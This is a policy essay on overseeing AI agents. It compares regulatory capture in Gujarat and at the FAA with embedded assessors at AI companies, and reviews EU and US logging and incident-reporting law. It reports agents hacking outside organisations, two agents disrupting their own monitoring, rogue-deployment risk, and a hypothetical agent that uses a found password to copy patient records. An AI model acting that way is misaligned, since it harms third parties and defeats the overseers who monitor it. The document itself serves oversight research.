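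The findings of the two experiments are compatible. Assigning auditors at random stops a factory from picking a friendly auditor, but choosing which factories to inspect at random wastes visits if the regulator already has a rough idea of where the worst pollution is. An overseer of AI agents could therefore assign reviewers at random but let them pick most of the transcripts they read, and add a random sample to catch problems nobody suspected.

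### Boeing's employees and the FAA

A government monitor can delegate its checks to the company it oversees. The FAA must certify every new airliner design, but it lacks the staff to check everything itself. Since 2009 it has let Boeing run an internal unit of people on Boeing's payroll who approve much of the work on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

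During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A congressional investigation also cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

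Deception does not fully explain why the MAX kept flying. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

The case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test. Boeing had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law signed less than a month before the first crash. But delegation also served a public purpose, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's did. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Nolan McCarty suggesting that even a regulator devoted to the public interest may have to rely on companies' expertise in complicated industries. Flying also remained very safe overall, so this looks more like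 weak capture than strong capture.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each member of such units and barred manufacturers from interfering with the members' work. Manufacturers still pay the members' salaries, which is much closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
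| Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | Part of the successful Gujarat package | How much it achieves alone |
| A fixed fee from a common fund | Part of the same package | Whether it works if companies supply the money |
| Another body repeats some of the checks | Part of the package, with tentative evidence of a separate effect | Whether the checkers stay honest over many years |
| Pay for accuracy | Reported pollution jumped when it began | Whether something else caused the jump |
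| Rotation | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports | Whether it helps when companies cannot choose the next auditor |
| Limits on later employment | Not tested in Gujarat | Whether they change decisions, and how many experts they deter |

Auditor rotation probably failed in Gujarat because the factory chose the replacement, so auditors known for leniency still got work. Rotation might do more good if auditors were also assigned independently.

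Some argue for limiting later employment because an overseer who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several decisions that favoured the industry, then left for a senior post at a company the agency regulated. They consider capture plausible in such cases but unproven. A long ban could also discourage good candidates in a field as small as AI evaluation. McCarty suggests giving a regulator's specialists careers that depend less on the industry, which might reduce the temptation without a ban.

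Rechecking auditors' readings and paying auditors for accuracy worked in Gujarat partly because a pollution reading has a right answer. Two honest reviewers can disagree about whether an AI agent understood that it lacked permission. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that could help, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI agents, an overseer could secretly add transcripts with known faults to those an assessor reads, and base part of the fee on how many the assessor finds.

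Assignments would also have to last longer. An auditor in Gujarat could measure a factory's pollution in a day, while an assessor might need months to understand an AI company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year when auditors have a lot to learn about each client. Longer terms would let the assessor learn enough to be useful, but would also give them more time to adopt the company's point of view.

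## Outside assessors inside AI companies

The reform in Gujarat stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors, but AI companies still choose theirs. In 2026 several of these companies let outside researchers examine internal models, data and monitoring records, and some of the researchers began working in the companies' offices. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with some of the access its employees have. No law required these arrangements, so their terms depended on what each company would accept.

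### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early attempt at outside assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

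In its public report, METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the warning was well founded, but METR could not make a company act on it.

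The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each could redact any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot without readers being told, so a fifth company could have joined, disliked what METR was finding and withdrawn.

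METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies influenced these terms. It also objected to fewer redactions than it might have, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but letting companies exit silently is a bigger problem, because those with the worst results have the most reason to do it.

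### The September pledges

Outside assessors used to test most models in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can check those procedures by testing the model alone.

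In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, called for embedded assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then set out what such a promise should mean in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted assessors to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Companies could redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as customers' privacy, security or intellectual property. Assessors would also need protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue even if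 their conclusions were unflattering.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them would give a company time to fix problems before an assessor makes those problems public. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that a company had failed to monitor some of its agents.

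The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is looser than Altman's, because a company can work with an evaluator without giving it the access an employee has.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Syzov (2026) reports in *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (in Ukrainian) that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

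Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident inspectors in large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot send them away.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, whose part is most relevant to agent monitoring, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can read transcripts and monitoring records from the run, test saved versions of the model and set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

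METR can search the transcripts using different methods from OpenAI's, so it could find misbehaviour that both the company's monitor and its employees missed. But a good result for one training run would be weak evidence about the agents that OpenAI's staff use every day.

OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors, along the lines of a proposal for "control assessments" that METR published in October. In such tests, the testers typically make an agent attempt forbidden actions and count how many the monitor flags. This gives a detection rate, which cannot be calculated from a list of past incidents because the list leaves out everything the monitor missed.

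Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

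Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and with credible partners. OpenAI is giving outsiders access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which goes far beyond letting them test a finished product. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

The agreements still fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what staff are worried about.

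OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. This is only partly convincing, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. OpenAI also said it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors, which is plausible, but it has not committed to a date for giving them employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which shows how much less the accord requires.

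### What companies can redact

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
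| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whether METR considers a redaction justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

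The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most damaging of these restrictions. If Transluce found that an unreleased model tended to attack other organisations' computers, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not warn the organisations at risk in its public report.

Money is less of a problem for the assessors' independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both companies provided free computing. But each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access.

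### Conversations with employees

Apollo can publish information from an employee conversation only if it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

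The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than an informal remark. But OpenAI can also use the rule to keep a true and important fact out of the report. Readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which could be as minor as a misunderstanding or as serious as a month without monitoring.

OpenAI's rules also make it harder for employees to report a problem in confidence. The company has a list of staff approved to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

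OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to be careful. In October the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

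The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidential material, but the firings could still have made other employees afraid to talk to assessors. Whoever is right, a written rule that says what staff may tell an assessor, and protects them when they follow it, would help.

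### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, compared with less than four on OpenAI's premises for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

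In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. But METR says in the opening statement that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

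That is a serious reason, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on a question where the evidence is ambiguous.

The published evidence supports a wide range of estimates. METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can check these analyses, but they do not explain why METR favoured a figure near two. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

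METR's report included a table listing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that report, but the terms of METR's new access limit redactions to agreed categories. Whether that leads to more disclosure will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

Outside readers have still told the public things that Anthropic's own reports did not. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

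METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An earlier review by METR (2026) also found faults in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's February risk report concluded that the risk was very low, but it relied on a small survey of staff who used its models and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do the work in question. The most useful part of the review was its criticism of the evidence, which a summary reporting only METR's agreement would have left out.

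### Checking claims or publishing evidence

Apollo and METR's Ajeya Cotra have different ideas about what assessors should do. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims and that assessors try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this approach and will examine four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

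A single transcript could disprove that claim, but proving it is much harder. Suppose assessors read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts at subversion. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 1,000 contained an attempt. Over 20 million runs, up to about 20,000 could still contain one. An automated search of every transcript would lower that limit only if it reliably recognised subversion.

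In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks most companies' claims are still too vague to verify. She wants assessors to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the assessors' work. Other companies could also learn which safety measures work. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

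Her argument is strong as long as nobody agrees on how to measure these risks, and METR's report on Anthropic shows how hard it is to put into practice. Claims are more useful when the question is narrow. For example, an assessor with access to the logs could check whether every agent run last month had a working monitor, and report the answer in one sentence without revealing company secrets.

### The security risk of letting outsiders in

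Thieves can also target the assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

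Transluce will use computers supplied by OpenAI, on OpenAI's premises. This reduces the risk of theft but leaves the evidence in the company's custody, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

Testing can also endanger people unconnected to the company or the assessor, and being independent of the company doesn't make an assessor good at containing agents. Some of the intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models took place in environments run by outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no commercial reason to cut corners, also had an incident in its own testing.

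An outside tester therefore needs monitoring too, and someone else should be able to examine its records after an incident. METR said in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is reassuring, but it has the same limits as a company's report on itself.

### Who counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum says that AI companies should not own or govern their assessors, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on their findings. Anthropic's criteria rule out assessors that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. The difference matters for large firms such as Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic has chosen as one of its evaluators. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. It is far too big to depend on Anthropic,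 but the partnership could count as significant other business under the Forum's criteria.

Accounting firms have also offered to assess AI companies. They are used to examining confidential records and have professional rules on conflicts of interest. They would also gain a new source of fees, and those that sell consulting to AI companies would have a second reason to please these clients. Many signatories of the Forum's letter have a similar interest, since they run organisations that evaluate AI.

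Past cooperation can compromise an assessor even when no money is involved. Apollo has helped OpenAI test its methods for preventing models from scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. If those methods turned out to work badly, Apollo would have to consider whether it should have noticed earlier. But that experience also taught its staff what to look for, which few people outside the AI companies know.

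A ban on all such ties would leave very few qualified assessors. A more practical option would be for an assessor with different ties to repeat part of the work, as the college engineers did in Gujarat. For Apollo's assessment, a second team could read a random sample of the same transcripts without knowing Apollo's conclusions.

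## What the law requires of agent records

Some laws require companies to keep records of AI systems or report serious incidents, but no law made OpenAI or Anthropic admit outside assessors. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. It requires companies to log what some AI systems do and show authorities the logs on request. However, the companies keep the logs themselves, and the logging rules don't cover most agents. In the United States, California and New York have passed incident-reporting laws, and members of Congress have proposed several ways to put AI companies under outside evaluation.

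### Logs of high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until December 2027, the Act does not require a company with a hiring agent to log anything the agent does.

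The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. If a bank builds a loan agent on an OpenAI model, the bank is the agent's provider and OpenAI is the model's provider.

| Article | Main duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
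| 21 | Give authorities access to those logs after a reasoned request | Provider |
| 26 | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and report serious incidents | Deployer |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the national authority | Provider |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. The Act doesn't specify whether a hiring agent's log must include every tool call or the model's written reasoning.

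*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that companies should log each consequential action. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data, and each action may look harmless alone, but together they can amount to theft. One commenter, Remy Wehrung, replied that regulators don't oversee banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Another, Henri Sirkkavaara, pointed out that banks score every transaction for risk and send only a small fraction to a person for review. Sirkkavaara's comparison fits agents better, because software can record every tool call without anyone reading them all.

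A six-month retention period would have preserved the transcripts of most of the incidents that OpenAI discovered late in 2026, but in some cases by only a month or two. Companies also have to keep only the logs "under their control", so a deployer can't be blamed for failing to keep a supplier's copy if the supplier stores nothing. Data protection law can require earlier deletion.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of products such as toys, will enforce these rules. They can ask a provider for its logs and, under the EU's general rules on product safety, make unannounced inspections. METR lacked roughly this power at OpenAI. But nobody routinely sends the authorities logs, so they have to know that something is worth asking about.

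Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

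### Agents outside the high-risk rules

Whether the high-risk rules apply depends much more on an agent's purpose than on its permissions. The rules don't cover the traveller's hotel-booking agent, even though it has an email account and a payment card, or an ordinary coding agent that can delete a company's files. They do cover an agent that ranks job applicants, even if all it can do is read CVs and write a list.

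A system on the list is exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

A deployer can also make an agent subject to the rules by changing its purpose. If a small firm uses a general office assistant to choose whom to interview, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties in the table.

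These boundaries make sense for a law about unfair decisions, but they fit the incidents of 2026 poorly. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers were doing research or cybersecurity tests, and neither is on the list.

### The Commission's powers over model developers

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

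Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that handed over a misleading selection of transcripts would therefore risk a fine as well as criticism in an outsider's report.

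OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for incident reports. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but the code sets no such period for transcripts in which nobody has yet noticed a problem.

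The Commission is now using its powers to request information from AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave its AI Office documents after their agents hacked outside organisations, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

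*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing both companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during internal work, and legal experts told reporters in October that the exemption might put such testing outside the Commission's authority. Stanciuc's account gives the opposing view, that the incidents could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

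The Act's text supports both sides. It exempts testing before release, but it also requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks that may stem from a model's "development". The exemption looks weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already publicly available when some of the agents attacking Hugging Face ran on it. The attack ended in July, after the developers' duties began but before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

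If the companies are right, the Commission would have little power over evaluations before release, which is where OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring was weakest.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

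Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach from the day OpenAI documented it internally, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency. But a developer that searches its records less carefully will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

The definition of an incident is narrow. In California, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the two OpenAI agents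 that disrupted their own monitoring in October meet that standard.

A broader federal draft from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), counted any loss of control of a frontier model, and any failure of its risk-mitigation measures, as a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft did not require anyone to be hurt, although it left out the deception that the state laws include. If read literally, the draft could require a report every time a user tricks a model into answering a forbidden question. A regulator might then receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook one about a break-in.

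### Four proposals in Washington

The June draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, and three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. None of these is law, and bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

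*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional proposals. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises Anthropic's proposal.

| Proposal | Who would examine the company | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department could block it | Remain |
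| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary could block it | Remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | Commerce would have to persuade a federal court | Mostly overridden for frontier AI; Anthropic has promised to revise the wording |

These proposals mainly change who does the analysis, one of the six jobs of monitoring. Recording and custody would apparently stay with the companies, so an evaluator could read only what a company had chosen to log and had not yet deleted, unless the regulator also set rules for logging.

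The SAFE AI Act would change access the most, because its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An organisation that an agent had hacked could then seek compensation, which would give developers a financial reason to monitor their agents. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

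Government agencies can also have too few evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which developers could release a model if the federal evaluator missed a deadline. An understaffed agency could therefore let models be released before it had finished evaluating them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) makes a related argument for private evaluators, describing private organisations as more agile than a federal regulator and better able to use the AI companies' own technology.

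Payment is the weak point of private evaluation. Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Gujarat's factories also paid fees that did not formally depend on the results, and their auditors still invented readings to keep the business.

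Licensing evaluators, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act proposed, would help remove the worst ones. But Gujarat also certified its auditors, so licensing would not be enough if companies could still choose their evaluators.

The July version would also have kept much of the analysis private. PolicyRisk says it exempted assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Developers could have kept sensitive material confidential but would have had to give the regulator unredacted copies. A public official could then have checked the redacted evidence, which is better than METR's arrangement with Anthropic, where readers had to trust METR alone on that evidence.

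The White House is moving faster than Congress. Besides the voluntary accord in September, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### An agent in a hospital's records

Suppose a Munich firm that handles insurance claims builds an agent on an American developer's model and asks it to collect the documents for one claim. The agent finds a hospital employee's password in an old email, signs in to the hospital's system and copies the files of 4,000 patients.

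The claims firm holds the transcript, which shows where the agent found the password and whether it questioned if it was allowed to use it. The developer may have a copy of the model's inputs and outputs for 30 days, or no copy if it has agreed with the firm to store nothing. The hospital's log shows only that an employee signed in and opened an unusual number of files.

| Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Condition |
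|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach | Unless the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk |
| Hospital | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | If the incident is significant under the EU's cybersecurity rules |
| Claims firm, as provider of the agent | Market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days | Only if the agent is high-risk and the rules have started |
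| Model developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | If it learns of the incident and the incident counts as serious |

The hospital may also have to tell the patients. The AI Act does not class collecting documents as a high-risk purpose, so it would not require the claims firm to keep the transcript or report anything. If the agent also set prices for people's health insurance, it would be high-risk from December 2027. Copying patients' files could then count as a serious incident, because data protection is a fundamental right.

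Even then, Article 73 would require the report to go to an authority, not to the hospital. The hospital has the shortest deadlines but the least information about what happened, and it may never notice the intrusion. A duty to warn the victim directly would fix this more cheaply than any new database.

If the firm and the hospital were in California, the hospital would have 15 business days to tell the state health department and the patients. Federal law would give it up to 60 days to notify the federal health department. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because nobody was injured and the theft is far below the catastrophic threshold. If the agent had instead shut down equipment and injured a patient, the developer might have to report a loss of control within 15 days. The claims firm would still have no duty under SB 53, which covers only developers, so the developer might not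 learn of the injury until a lawyer contacted it.

### Cost, overlapping rules and access by the state

Industry critics attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The regime carried penalties of $1 million per violation, but the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says the July bill's coverage depends on substantial spending on AI research, which would also spare smaller companies.

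The objection is stronger in the EU, where a small company can be the provider or deployer of a high-risk system. Securing the records and having someone competent review them costs far more than storing them. A firm whose agent makes 1,000 runs a day, at 100 kilobytes each, would accumulate about 18 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The Act caps fines for small firms at the lower of its two limits, so one with €2 million in turnover could pay at most €60,000 for a breach of the logging rules. A shared logging tool, built once by the model developer or an industry group, would reduce the cost more than an exemption would, and it would leave evidence if something went wrong.

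The complaint that rules overlap is fair. A single incident can have deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days in different places, with a different definition for each. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter of the July FRONTIER Act, wanted uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". The SAFE AI Act's sponsors prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

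Governments could remove much of the reporting burden by accepting the same short first report, due by the earliest of their deadlines, and asking their own questions later. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

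The most serious objection is to giving the state access to transcripts, because they contain the private messages of people who may not know an agent was involved. The AI Act limits this risk by leaving the logs with companies and requiring authorities to give reasons for a request and keep what they receive confidential. But it doesn't itself require a judge to approve the request, or anyone to tell people that an official has read their messages. Authorities could first request a list of the agent's log-ins and file transfers, and request the transcripts only if the list showed something wrong.

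The June draft in the United States would have spread information further by letting state attorneys general receive, if they chose, all the non-public information that its transparency and auditing rules produced. Trahan's office argued that with several enforcers, the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". That is a good reason to let states bring cases, but they could request evidence about a particular incident instead of receiving everything, which would leave fewer copies to steal.
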